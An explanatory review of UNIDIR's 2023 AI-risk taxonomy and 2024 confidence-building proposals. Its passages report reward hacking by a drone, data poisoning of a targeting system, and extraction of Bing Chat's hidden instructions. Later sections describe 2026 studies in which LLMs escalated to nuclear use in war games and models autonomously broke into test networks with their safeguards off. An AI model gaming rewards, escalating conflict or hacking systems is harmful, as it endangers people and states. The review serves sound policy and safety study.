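# UNIDIR's 2023 report on AI, international security and confidence-building measures

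## What is the report, and what was it meant to do?

In October 2023 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *AI and International Security*, by Ioana Puscas, a researcher in its Security and Technology Programme. It catalogues the ways artificial intelligence could cause or worsen conflict between states. Puscas sorts them into six categories, three covering weaknesses of the technology and the people who use it and three covering dangers to global security. UNIDIR intended the catalogue as groundwork for governments to start discussing confidence-building measures (CBMs) for AI. CBMs are usually voluntary steps, such as exchanging information or giving notice of military exercises, that states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of unintended conflict.

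Puscas proposes no confidence-building measures (CBMs), although the subtitle, "Understanding the Risks and Paving the Path for Confidence-Building Measures", could suggest otherwise. The executive summary states this and gives the reason, which is that CBMs are for the parties concerned to work out. Puscas also does not rank the risks. The text ends with six questions for later: what steps states could take at the multilateral level, whether and how national and regional efforts should contribute, which forum would suit a dedicated process, which approaches are realistic and feasible, what instruments (verification, for example) should support the measures, and who needs to take part. Nearly all of these are about procedure. None covers which of the risks in the preceding fifty pages a measure should tackle first, or what kind of measure suits what kind of risk.

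The 2023 report is the second of three publications from a UNIDIR project, all by Puscas. UNIDIR opened the project in December 2022 with a short framing paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which set out a first phase to map the risks and a second to work out with states and others which measures were attainable. The 2023 report completes the first phase. The second ended in July 2024 with a report that has the same main title as the framing paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The 2024 report contains the list of possible measures, the reactions of a group of states, and the questions about matching measures to risks.

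Puscas starts with risks because, according to the framing paper, specialists study them piecemeal, each technical community in its own field, so policymakers never get a picture of how the problems connect. The framing paper was about military AI. By 2023 Puscas was also covering disinformation and the use of AI to help design chemical or biological weapons, and the 2024 report explicitly covers more than military uses. The wider scope gives a more complete account of the risks, but it also brings in companies and armed groups, which were never parties to the classic agreements between governments.

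The taxonomy in the 2023 report is one researcher's work and commits no government to anything, though the UN name may suggest more authority. UNIDIR is a research institute inside the UN, and states do not negotiate there. According to the United Nations (1991), the president of France proposed it in 1978, it opened in Geneva in 1980 as part of the UN's training and research institute, and the General Assembly made it autonomous in 1982. It is small, with a staff of 71, and voluntary contributions make up 95 per cent of its budget (UNIDIR, *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research*, 2025). In 2025 it raised $12 million from 44 donors, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (UNIDIR, *Funding and support*). According to a note at the front of the 2023 report, the author is solely responsible for the views in it, which do not necessarily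 reflect those of the UN, UNIDIR or the sponsors.

### Confidence-building measures before AI

Puscas adopts the definition used by the UN's disarmament office, which describes confidence-building measures (CBMs) as "planned procedures" for preventing hostilities, averting escalation, lowering military tension and building trust between countries. CBMs help each side interpret what the other is doing. A general who sees tanks moving towards the border has to guess whether this is an exercise or an invasion, and a notice sent some weeks earlier makes the guess easier. The notice doesn't remove the tanks or settle the dispute. Puscas writes in the framing paper that CBMs do not deal with the root causes of a conflict and need not limit what AI a country develops.

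The standard examples come from the Cold War. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline so that their leaders could communicate directly in a military crisis. It consisted of two telegraph circuits, one by wire and one by radio. Puscas notes in the 2024 report that the two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. A hotline helps only after something has gone wrong, by letting each leader explain a move before the other side acts on the worst interpretation of it.

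American and Soviet warships often met in international waters, where a collision or a mock attack could have started a conflict that neither government wanted. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to prevent such incidents. It set rules of acceptable behaviour, provided for notice of naval exercises and created a channel for the two militaries to consult each other, without limiting the size of either fleet.

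In the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, signed in Helsinki in 1975, 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, notify one another of them and allow observers, all on a voluntary basis. The agreement extended the idea beyond the two superpowers and brought the term "confidence-building measure" into diplomatic language. Later European agreements were stricter. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made measures verifiable, and the Vienna Document of 1990 added on-site inspections and annual exchanges of military information. The 1999 version of the Vienna Document also limited how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state could hold within three years. The progression from a telegraph line to on-site inspections took more than two decades, which is relevant to what a first set of CBMs for AI could achieve.

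The framing paper lists the well-known weaknesses of CBMs. They are voluntary, so nobody can enforce them, and many are hard to verify. States apply only the parts they like, deceive others, or change course when domestic politics changes. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, are supposed to submit forms about their laboratories, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes, but Puscas describes the returns as scant and inconsistent. Some states lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the bigger and more persistent problem. Even an honest return can increase the suspicion it was supposed to reduce, if an overworked ministry submits a form that contradicts what is publicly known about the country's biotechnology.

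However, the lack of legal force has sometimes encouraged states to join, and a practice that has lasted for decades acquires political weight. States have faced stern reactions when they abruptly dropped such practices, such as self-reporting in the nuclear field.

AI probably makes the verification problem worse. An observer at an exercise can count tanks, but cannot tell by looking at a drone whether a person or a model picks its targets. Puscas writes at the end of the 2023 report that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a discrete capability, so CBMs for it may need new approaches, and even the lessons of cybersecurity may only partly apply.

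Others had worked on confidence-building measures for AI before UNIDIR. In January 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote *AI and International Stability* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The framing paper devotes a box to their main suggestion, an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 naval incidents agreement. It would set rules of behaviour for autonomous military systems, provide for sharing information about their deployment, and give militaries channels to consult each other. Two months before the 2023 report came out, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues from OpenAI, the University of California, Berkeley, and other organisations published *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop on the same subject.

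### What counts as a risk, and how to sort the risks

Puscas quotes two standard definitions of risk but uses neither. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers good surprises as well as bad ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its AI framework of January 2023, combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. With the NIST definition, one can at least try to compare different kinds of risk. If one multiplies probability by consequences, a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths (100 expected deaths) outweighs a one-in-ten chance of a hundred deaths (10).

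In the 2023 report, Puscas uses a definition of risk that is narrower in subject: a way in which AI may make armed conflict more likely or otherwise harm international security. This could happen through accidents and escalation, through effects that states struggle to contain (from the use of certain weapons, for example), or through rising tension and worsening relations between states. The definition is also looser, because it doesn't include probability. It is good enough for drawing up an agenda, but it doesn't help a diplomat with time to negotiate only one measure decide whether a stray drone deserves more attention than a faulty intelligence summary.

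Puscas drew the structure of the taxonomy mainly from a 2021 classification of security risks in commercial space missions. Puscas also cites two earlier ways of classifying AI risks.

One classification of the risks of military AI comes from RAND, an American research organisation, which did the work for the US Air Force in 2017 and 2018. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes ethical, operational and strategic risks. The ethical risks concern the law of armed conflict, accountability, human dignity and privacy. The operational risks are that unreliability, hacking or accidents could stop a system from doing what its commander intends. The strategic risks are that AI could make war more likely, escalate a war under way, or spread to malicious actors.

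Puscas's scheme looks less novel next to RAND's. RAND's operational risks correspond closely to Puscas's risks of the technology, and both schemes include escalation and proliferation. Puscas adds miscalculation as a separate category and drops the ethical one. The omission follows from the definition of risk, which is about relations between states. It is also defensible for CBMs, on RAND's reasoning. Morgan and colleagues doubted that China's professed ethical concerns were genuine, but thought that Beijing and Moscow did care about the operational and strategic risks, since no leader wants weapons that are unreliable or that an enemy can hack. They therefore recommended exploring CBMs with both countries. Adversaries need a shared interest before they will agree on anything, and they are more likely to share an interest in avoiding accidents than in protecting human dignity.

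The other scheme comes from *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a British paper written for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute and for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. It sorts risks by when they arise in the life of a system. The first stage is design, training and testing, which includes security holes such as the one that let researchers get Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. The second is immediate deployment and usage, which includes accidents and malicious uses. (Puscas mistakenly calls this stage "development and usage".) The third is longer-term deployment and diffusion, which covers slow changes that can happen without a malfunction, such as the decay of human judgement or a shift of power between countries.

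The life-cycle scheme is practical because regulators can use the stage to work out when to step in and whom to approach. It suits Puscas's purpose less well because Janjeva and colleagues were advising the UK government on AI across the whole economy, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to separate guidance. They also do not rank risks.

In the 2023 report, Puscas imagines a surveillance drone that loses its way over cluttered terrain and crosses into a neighbour's airspace at a time of high tension. Under the life-cycle scheme, this is a result of poor testing or careless deployment, so it is up to the developer or the operator to fix it. Puscas's scheme lists it twice, as a safety failure and as a possible start of escalation. The second entry is the useful one for a foreign ministry, which cannot fix another country's navigation software but can agree in advance on what to do about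 stray drones.

### Sources, reviewers and money

The report has no chapter on method, but the acknowledgements and notes show how Puscas did the research. It is mostly a literature review, with about 190 notes citing machine-learning papers, think-tank studies and UN documents. Puscas also uses invented scenarios, like the one with the drone, to show how a technical fault could turn into a crisis. Puscas admits in the conclusion that some of the worst cases are partly speculative, because nothing like them has happened.

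The report also draws on interviews with seven experts, one of them anonymous. The named ones include Helen Toner and Andrew Lohn, who have both written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. The interviews mostly support points in the text, and sometimes they are the only support. For example, the statement that "98% of researchers work on making AI more capable, not safer" is a remark by Hendrycks, and Puscas cites no count behind it. It is better read as a sign of how worried a specialist was in April 2023 than as a statistic. RAND had consulted more people, interviewing 29 experts and surveying about 2,500 Americans online.

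The Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft funded the programme, on top of UNIDIR's core funding. Microsoft, the only company among them, develops and sells AI. All five permanent members of the Security Council give to the institute, but none was sponsoring this programme specifically at that point. France, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom had joined the sponsors by the time of the 2024 report.

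Four outside experts reviewed the text: Benjamin Boudreaux, Lauren Kahn, Anna Knack and Sarah Shoker. All four knew the subject well and had ties to the literature Puscas was building on. Boudreaux co-wrote the RAND study, Kahn had written with Horowitz on CBMs for military AI, Knack had commented on drafts of the British paper, and Shoker was the first author of the OpenAI–Berkeley proceedings. Lohn, one of the interviewees, contributed to both the RAND study and those proceedings. The reviewers' approval is good evidence that Puscas described the field's thinking accurately, but weaker evidence that the field had thought of everything or that officials in Beijing or Moscow would map the subject the same way.

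## What risks does the report identify, and how does one lead to another?

Puscas's first cluster, risks of AI technology, covers safety failures, attacks on AI systems, and problems in how people use those systems. The second, risks to global security, covers miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Problems in the first cluster often lead to problems in the second.

### Risks of AI technology

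A safety failure occurs when an AI system does the wrong thing without being attacked. A common cause is brittleness, which means that a system works well under certain conditions but tends to fail outside them. Puscas gives the example of a program that learned to recognise ships from thousands of images but misses one because the weather has changed. Even a well-built program can have this fault, which is hard to find because the program will do well in tests that use images similar to its training images. Puscas adds in a note that some newer systems, such as large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), cope better with unfamiliar input but have other safety problems.

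Other failures come from wrongly specified goals. Designers have to translate what they want into something a machine can pursue, often a score. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, the system gains or loses points for its actions and gradually settles on whatever scores best. Suppose the designers want a drone to find the military trucks in an area and give it a point for every detection. If it can earn more points by circling over one corner and detecting the same truck repeatedly than by searching the whole area, it will learn to circle. Researchers call this reward hacking. An officer who relied on the drone's count could report a convoy where there was one truck. Puscas adapted the example from a well-known one about a cleaning robot that earned points for collecting dust and learned to scatter the dust and collect it again. Developers find and fix many such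 faults in training, but Puscas doubts that they can find them all.

For deliberate attacks, Puscas uses the standard division in computer security:

- An attack on confidentiality extracts information about a model or about the data behind it.
- An attack on integrity makes the system give wrong answers. In one experiment, researchers made subtle changes to a 3D-printed turtle, and an image classifier took it for a rifle.
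- An attack on availability slows the system down or stops it, which matters most when it has to react in real time.

Puscas thinks attackers have the advantage. Engineers can often patch ordinary software, but they may have to retrain a learned model to fix it, and a model that resists one attack may become less accurate or remain vulnerable to others. Developers also reuse one another's models and code, so an attacker who finds a way into one drone may be able to get into every drone that uses the same model or code.

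In one of the report's scenarios, a combat drone is looking for a convoy of military vehicles. An outsider has tampered with the data used to tell enemy vehicles from others, so the drone marks civilian buses as targets. Its confidence score is high and the operation is moving fast, so the remote operators approve the strike. In a second version, the operators notice the deception and switch off the recognition software. Nobody dies, but the operators trust the system less afterwards and take longer to find the real convoy.

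The operators who approve the strike show automation bias, which means relying too much on what an automated system reports or recommends. They miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or they follow a wrong recommendation. The bias gets worse when a system has performed well for a long time, because operators tend to stop checking it. Too little trust is also a risk, because people then ignore a system that is right.

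The one real military accident in the report happened in 2003, when the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F-18, and killed three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. Their displays were confusing, and they lacked the training for such a complex system. They trusted the machine, and investigators did not find them negligent. A human veto is therefore a weak safeguard if the person holding it lacks the time and knowledge to use it.

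Puscas attributes the deaths to human–machine interaction and writes that the system itself did not fail. But the accident was at least partly a safety failure. According to the same chapter, operational training had already shown that the Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the army neither corrected the fault nor told trainees about it.

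### Risks to global security

Miscalculation is a decision based on a wrong reading of an adversary's behaviour or of a military situation. Puscas argues that AI in intelligence work could have consequences as serious as those of autonomous weapons, because it can influence the decision to use force at all. Publicly available material accounts for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of intelligence activity in many countries, and AI is good at sifting it. In April 2023 a technology company demonstrated battle-management software in which an LLM answered questions, gathered intelligence and proposed courses of action. Such a tool can be wrong if its data are biased, someone has tampered with it, or the situation is new, and its bad guesses can look as polished as its good ones. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist whom Puscas interviewed, suggested that intelligence reports for senior leaders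 may need to disclose whether AI wrote them.

Governments can also misjudge each other's AI. A state that overestimates its rival's progress may rush its own systems into service, giving the rival a real reason to worry.

Escalation means that a conflict grows in scope or intensity. It is intentional when a state knowingly crosses a line to send a signal or gain something. It is accidental when it results from a mistake, such as the incorrect use of a weapon. It is inadvertent when a state's deliberate act crosses a line that matters to its adversary, without the state meaning to escalate. Better engineering can prevent some accidents but does little about inadvertent escalation, because the weapon may work perfectly and the two governments still disagree about what its use meant.

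AI's speed makes all three harder to manage. Puscas notes that leaders in past crises mostly looked for a way out, and that accidental wars have been rare. Machines that fight each other may leave leaders no time to find one. In another of the scenarios, an air-defence system around a military base has eight seconds to respond once it detects a threat. It mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a missile attack and starts launching interceptors. Other states' early-warning systems identify the interceptors as an incoming attack, and their governments may order a counter-attack. The Patriot crews had ten seconds and a veto, but Puscas mentions no operator in this scenario.

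Puscas expected nuclear-armed states to be slow to put AI into nuclear command and control, because the technology was too vulnerable and unpredictable. Early warning seemed a likelier use. An algorithm could pick out unusual troop movements from masses of sensor data, but if it misread them, it could raise the alert level for no reason. AI used in conventional forces could also increase nuclear danger. If better sensors and drones allow those forces to find and destroy a country's missiles, that country may fear losing its ability to strike back and become readier to use nuclear weapons early.

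Disinformation is in the same category, because escalation depends on what leaders believe. A faked video could make an attack seem imminent. During a nuclear crisis, one state could also use disinformation to turn the other's public against its leaders.

Proliferation covers the spread of weapons and of AI itself. AI tools that search for new medicines can also propose toxic molecules, as researchers showed in 2022, and AI can make specialist biology easier to learn. In the 2023 report, Puscas calls the barriers between designing a molecule on a computer and making it "small", because so many companies sell chemical synthesis. In *AI Risks Taxonomy*, UNIDIR's short version of the report, Puscas more cautiously warns that computer-based laboratory results may not translate easily into physical weapons. The later wording is better because someone who has a toxic molecule still has to produce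 it in quantity and deliver it.

The other parts of this category are cyber weapons, autonomous weapons and AI software. LLMs could help people write malicious code, and openly available models make that harder to prevent. Uncrewed aircraft are fairly cheap, and simple autonomy is not difficult to add. Loitering munitions are drones that circle an area until they find something to attack. Puscas cites a catalogue of 24 of them, in which the autonomous functions have grown steadily. Software costs very little to copy and adapt, so armed groups as well as states can obtain it, and export controls designed for hardware work poorly.

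### From a stray drone to an exchange of fire

The example of a surveillance drone that strays over a tense border shows how these risks connect. Because an enemy can jam or falsify satellite navigation, the drone's developers added software that navigates visually, trained on a mix of real footage and simulated flights. This software, meant to protect the drone from such attacks, is the part that will fail.

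In Puscas's scenario, the drone's vision system fails over mountains, lakes and villages, and the drone crosses the border. The neighbouring state may interpret the flight as a provocation or an attack and immediately respond with force.

The other categories help explain how the fault leads to the shooting. The operators have watched the drone navigate well for weeks, so they show automation bias and don't check its position when no alarm sounds. The neighbour's officers see a military aircraft on their side of the border but don't know about the software fault. If they conclude that it is scouting for an attack, they have miscalculated. They shoot it down, regarding this as ordinary defence of their airspace. The first state still believes the drone was on its own side of the border, so it regards the shooting as aggression. The accident has led to inadvertent escalation, although each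 side did what seemed reasonable given the information it had.

The chance that a vision fault leads to an exchange of fire depends heavily on the steps in between, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that the fault sends one flight in 100 towards the border, that the operators miss one in ten of these, that the neighbour fires on one in ten intruders, and that one shooting in ten draws return fire. Together, these chances produce one exchange of fire in 100,000 flights, or about one in 14 years at 20 flights a day. Now suppose that the drone stays the same but a crisis raises each of the last two chances to one in two. An exchange would then happen once in 4,000 flights, or once in 200 days.

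### Weak points of the taxonomy

Puscas does not estimate, even roughly, how likely each scenario is, so a reader could easily conclude that a misread glare and an autonomous nuclear launch are about equally likely. The one real accident involved the Patriot, a system that followed programmed rules and did not learn from data. It is therefore good evidence about hurried operators but little evidence about machine learning.

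The categories also overlap. The report lists disinformation under escalation, but Puscas points out that false material on the internet can end up in intelligence reports because analysts rely so heavily on public sources, so it can also cause miscalculation. Hacking is in both clusters, as an attack on AI and as something AI helps people do. A more serious problem is that the six categories are different kinds of thing. Brittleness is a property of a machine, miscalculation is an error of judgement, and escalation may follow from either. In the drone scenario they are stages of one event, so it makes little sense for a diplomat to ask which is the bigger risk.

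Puscas anticipated much of this criticism. Puscas admits that some worst cases are speculative, describes the risks as interrelated and mutually reinforcing, and concedes that the boundaries between them are not always clear. The report leaves priorities to states, which may settle on certain risks at a later stage. The reply about overlap is convincing, since overlap does little harm in a checklist as long as nobody adds up the entries. The reply about priorities is only partly convincing. States do have to choose, since the measures are voluntary, but Puscas could have marked which risks had already killed people (the Patriot), which ones researchers had demonstrated in experiments (the turtle) and which were imagined (the nuclear launch platform), and still have left the choice to governments.

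The report was also meant to help give states a shared vocabulary of risk, but it has had limited success in this. Garcia (2026), in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, lists Puscas's study as a reference but finds no universally accepted risk framework for military AI.

### Three judgements of 2023 and the later evidence

Puscas expected militaries to adopt AI forecasting tools slowly, but thought that LLMs might lead to new tools for commanders. The second expectation proved more accurate, as several countries now use AI decision support on the battlefield, according to Garcia. Researchers have used only simulations to study how LLMs would behave in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64 per cent for GPT-5.2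 to 86 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. None chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

In Payne's games, the program occasionally simulated an accident by replacing a player's move with a more aggressive one and telling only that player. This happened in 86 per cent of games, which reflects the rules more than the models' behaviour. The models' responses are more informative. Some decided to exploit the accident because it made them look dangerously unpredictable. GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out nuclear war twice, both times after an accident had pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

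The games also cast doubt on one mechanism in the 2023 report. Puscas repeated a suggestion that AI systems might lack loss aversion and other human biases, and so would escalate where people hesitate. But GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of games without a deadline, and in every game with a deadline, where defeat would have been final. This looks a lot like loss aversion, although Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios.

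A larger study found more restraint. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for advice in 76 escalation scenarios. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of the answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and under 2 per cent recommended using them. These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's, because giving a single piece of advice is very different from playing a long game with an opponent and a winner. Inconsistency is the more worrying result for decision support. When Jensen and colleagues put the same question five times, with the options in random order, the models gave the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, they recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which a commander who asked only once would not see.

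Puscas's expectation that states would be slow to adopt AI in nuclear command is still plausible but hard to check, since states keep the details secret. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those statements cover the final decision but don't rule out AI in early warning or in the assessments that reach a leader, where Puscas thought it more likely to appear.

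AI's cyber capabilities have changed the most since the report. In 2023, Puscas wrote that one could not rule out LLMs producing malicious code. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) now tests whether models can take over entire simulated company networks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network in every completed run, without human help and although the testers had planted no way in. A model had first completed a much easier test only in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts against a weakly defended network. AISI estimated that this easier test would take a human expert 20 hours.

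The December test was limited because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the fastest run cost about $50 in computing, so almost anyone who can get such a model without its safeguards could afford an attempt.

How soon that happens depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by four to five months on AISI's set of 70 cyber tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The gap is wider on whole networks, and AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps of 2026. Puscas's concern about the spread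 of AI itself now looks better founded than it did in 2023, and for cyber weapons the delay may be only months.

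## Which confidence-building measures were proposed, and how did states rate them?

In the 2024 report, Puscas turned from the risks of AI to what states could do about them, and began by classifying the confidence-building measures that states have agreed on in other fields.

### Actions to take and actions to avoid

The typology divides CBMs by whether states take actions or avoid them. States share information under transparency measures and work together under cooperation measures. Under constraint measures, they avoid certain actions by accepting limits on their forces or behaviour.

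The example of transparency comes from outer space, where a UN expert group recommended in 2013 that states notify one another of planned launches, of manoeuvres that could endanger other spacecraft, and of objects falling back to Earth out of control. For cooperation, Puscas cites cyber diplomacy, where states name officials whom other governments can contact about an incident. The example of constraint is the 1999 Vienna Document. Besides its three-year limit on the largest exercises, it limits how many exercises with more than 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks a state can hold in a year.

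The types can overlap, because a state that promises to announce troop movements also promises, in effect, not to move troops unannounced. Puscas counts a measure as a constraint only if its wording explicitly calls for restraint. States have agreed to constraints less often at the UN than in bilateral or regional deals.

The space experts also suggested that, before adopting a measure, states should be able to say who will carry it out, what it involves, why it is worth doing, when and how it will happen, and how anyone could confirm that it had happened. Confirmation is the hard part for AI, because outsiders can check whether a defence ministry has published its testing methods but can hardly check whether it follows them.

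Puscas asked UNIDIR's specialists in other fields what AI diplomats could learn from them. Cyber capabilities are hard to observe, so states rely on what each government reports about itself, and the specialists regarded taking part in the UN's cyber working group as itself a confidence-building measure. In outer space, governments spent so long balancing openness against secrecy that companies wrote their own best practices to protect their investments. With biological weapons, the forms that states fill in can become outdated as science advances.

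The same could easily happen to measures for AI. But Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that the pace of AI matters less than the pace at which militaries can absorb it, which is slow enough for an agreement to stay useful for years. This is plausible for nuclear risks, the paper's subject. It is less so for cyber weapons, because AI models went from beating a weakly defended test network to beating a hardened one within eight months in 2026.

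### The ten suggestions

Puscas offered the list as "food for thought" and wrote that it did not necessarily reflect UNIDIR's position. The suggestions differ widely in scope:

1. States without a national AI strategy would commit to writing one, and others would share their experience.
2. Technical experts would work out common definitions and standards for AI safety, through working-level exchanges or a new international forum.
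3. States would promote legal reviews, which check whether a new weapon is lawful, for weapons that use AI. They could publish their methods or pay to train reviewers.
4. Militaries would discuss doctrine and rules of engagement with one another, including scenarios that could escalate.
5. Governments would fund civilian research on AI safety and cybersecurity and support Track II exchanges, which are unofficial talks between academics and other experts.
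6. States would agree on principles for particular high-risk uses of AI, possibly including uses to refrain from.
7. A code of conduct for autonomous weapons would set red lines and "rules of the road".
8. States would publish best practices and lessons from testing AI.
9. States would tighten their domestic controls against proliferation and misuse, and raise the risks of AI in other disarmament bodies.
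10. The UN would set up a group of governmental experts on CBMs for AI.

Only two of the ten proposed measures, the principles for high-risk uses and the code of conduct, involve explicit limits. The other eight are about sharing, talking, research or domestic policy.

Puscas leaves it to states to match measures to risks, but some matches are fairly clear. Sharing lessons from testing would help with brittleness. For example, one military could warn others that a certain kind of navigation software loses its position over mountains. Cybersecurity research would help protect AI systems from attack. Talks between militaries could reduce miscalculation and inadvertent escalation, because each side could explain in advance how it would treat a stray drone. To address proliferation, specialists in biological weapons could learn about AI at meetings they already attend.

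The ten suggestions address automation bias least well. It contributed to the Patriot accident, but none of the suggestions is specifically about operators. Militaries could cover automation bias in their talks or in what they publish about testing.

The stray drone example also shows why talks might reduce the risk more than better engineering. With the invented numbers used earlier, one flight in 4,000 led to an exchange of fire during a crisis. Halving the number of navigation faults would reduce this to one in 8,000. If talks instead led the neighbour to fire on one intruder in ten, as in calmer times, rather than one in two, the rate would fall to one in 20,000 with the same faulty software.

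### How states scored the options

UNIDIR discussed the list with selected states from all the UN's regional groups at a closed workshop in late May 2024. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Six of the ten suggestions had two versions, making 16 options to score. Participants rated each option from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for acceptability (whether it was politically feasible) and for impact (how much good they expected it to do).

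| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit to national AI strategies | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Military-to-military talks on escalation scenarios | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agreed principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| New UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The 16 options averaged about 3.2 for both acceptability and impact. Six scored higher for acceptability than for impact: both versions of the suggestion on national strategies, both versions of the one on civilian research, publishing lessons from testing, and raising AI in other disarmament bodies. Most of these would involve a state doing something at home, publishing something or letting experts talk. Nine options scored higher for impact, including the agreed principles, the code of conduct and both proposals for new institutions. The remaining option, tighter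 domestic controls, scored 3.3 on both.

The participants seem to have thought that the easiest steps were not the most useful. Agreed principles for high-risk uses had the highest impact score but scored 0.4 points lower on acceptability. Puscas suggests this is because they could lead to a politically binding document. Talks between militaries, which address similar dangers but require no commitment beyond the talks themselves, scored well on both impact and acceptability.

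New institutions were unpopular. The only options that scored below 3 for acceptability were the expert group and a new international forum on AI safety, which scored 2.8. Exchanges between national experts on the same safety questions scored 3.1, so participants seem to have objected more to the forum than to the subject. Puscas thinks that some feared duplication and that small delegations lacked the staff for another process. Some participants, however, gave new institutions high scores.

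Most of these differences are small, and Puscas does not state how many people voted. If 20 people voted and two of them had scored an option one point higher, its average would rise by 0.1, which is the entire gap between acceptability and impact for the military talks. A larger difference, such as 3.7 against 2.5, is more likely to be meaningful. Puscas calls the results illustrative and notes that a larger group might have scored the options differently.

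Average scores are also a poor way to predict whether rivals will agree to a measure. A hotline between the United States and China would need both to agree, even if many countries with little military AI rated the idea highly. Puscas does not disclose whether either state took part.

A measure can also get a middling score for opposite reasons. The code of conduct scored 3.0 for acceptability. Some states may mark it down because they don't want limits on autonomous weapons, and Puscas points out that others may do so because they want a treaty and fear that a voluntary code would weaken their case. Both camps sit in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Pakistan argued there in 2023 that CBMs complement binding rules but cannot replace them. Türkiye wanted to give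 CBMs priority, and the United Kingdom said that a treaty could not adequately serve the same purpose.

### Objections and replies

Some participants objected that AI has no agreed definition and is not a single technology, which makes it hard to write rules for. Others replied that states developed CBMs for outer space even though space weapons have no agreed definition either. In cyber diplomacy, European and North American states dealt with the same problem by exchanging lists of their national terms with explanations. These precedents are a good answer for measures that involve notices and conversations, since a state can report a stray drone without deciding whether its software counts as AI. They are less convincing for constraints, because a state that promises not to use AI for some purpose has to know what the promise covers.

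Reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention has been patchy, which is a reason to doubt that states would report honestly on AI. Puscas argues that long practice creates an expectation of compliance, but states have no such practice with AI yet, and their biological reporting has remained patchy despite years of it. Several participants asked for training, which would help states that lack staff but would not persuade those that are unwilling to report.

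The complaint about too many forums, reflected in the scores, also came up in the discussion. One participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". The reply was that parallel processes may be inevitable for such a complex subject. That is probably true, but a delegation of three people would still struggle to attend them all.

Participants also debated whether to start regionally or globally. Regional CBMs have worked well for cybersecurity, and rivals have often agreed on measures bilaterally. Supporters of a global process answered that small groups would develop separate standards that nobody could merge later, and that malicious actors would move to countries without standards. A few participants worried that the focus on risk would overshadow the benefits of AI, such as better protection of civilians in war.

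### Three other proposals

Horowitz and Scharre suggested an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement in 2021. It is narrower than Puscas's list, since its rules would cover only encounters between autonomous systems and other countries' forces. Its main advantage is that it partly avoids the verification problem, because outsiders can see whether a drone keeps its distance or opens fire even though they can't inspect its code.

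Horowitz and Scharre wanted rules that states would have no reason to break. In one example, a country announces that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back if attacked. If every country did the same, nobody would gain from starting a fight. The rule works less well for an armed drone that strays over a border by mistake. If the neighbour shoots at it, the drone fires back as announced, which starts the exchange of fire the rule was meant to prevent. The agreement would therefore also need its provisions for consultation, which could include a hotline for responding to incidents as they happen.

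They acknowledged the weaknesses of these measures. The United States and China signed agreements on maritime and air safety in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued. In the First World War, the older rules on attacking ships collapsed because submarines could not follow them without surfacing and exposing themselves. They also discussed keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas, but noted that states often dispute who owns the most dangerous areas. They presented these measures as ideas to study and did not specifically advocate any of them.

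The OpenAI–Berkeley workshop of 2023 was about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar tools. Companies build most of them, so Shoker and colleagues proposed measures that both companies and governments could carry out. The measures include crisis hotlines, incident sharing, watermarks on AI-generated content, joint exercises, and system cards, which are documents describing a model's purpose, limitations and test results.

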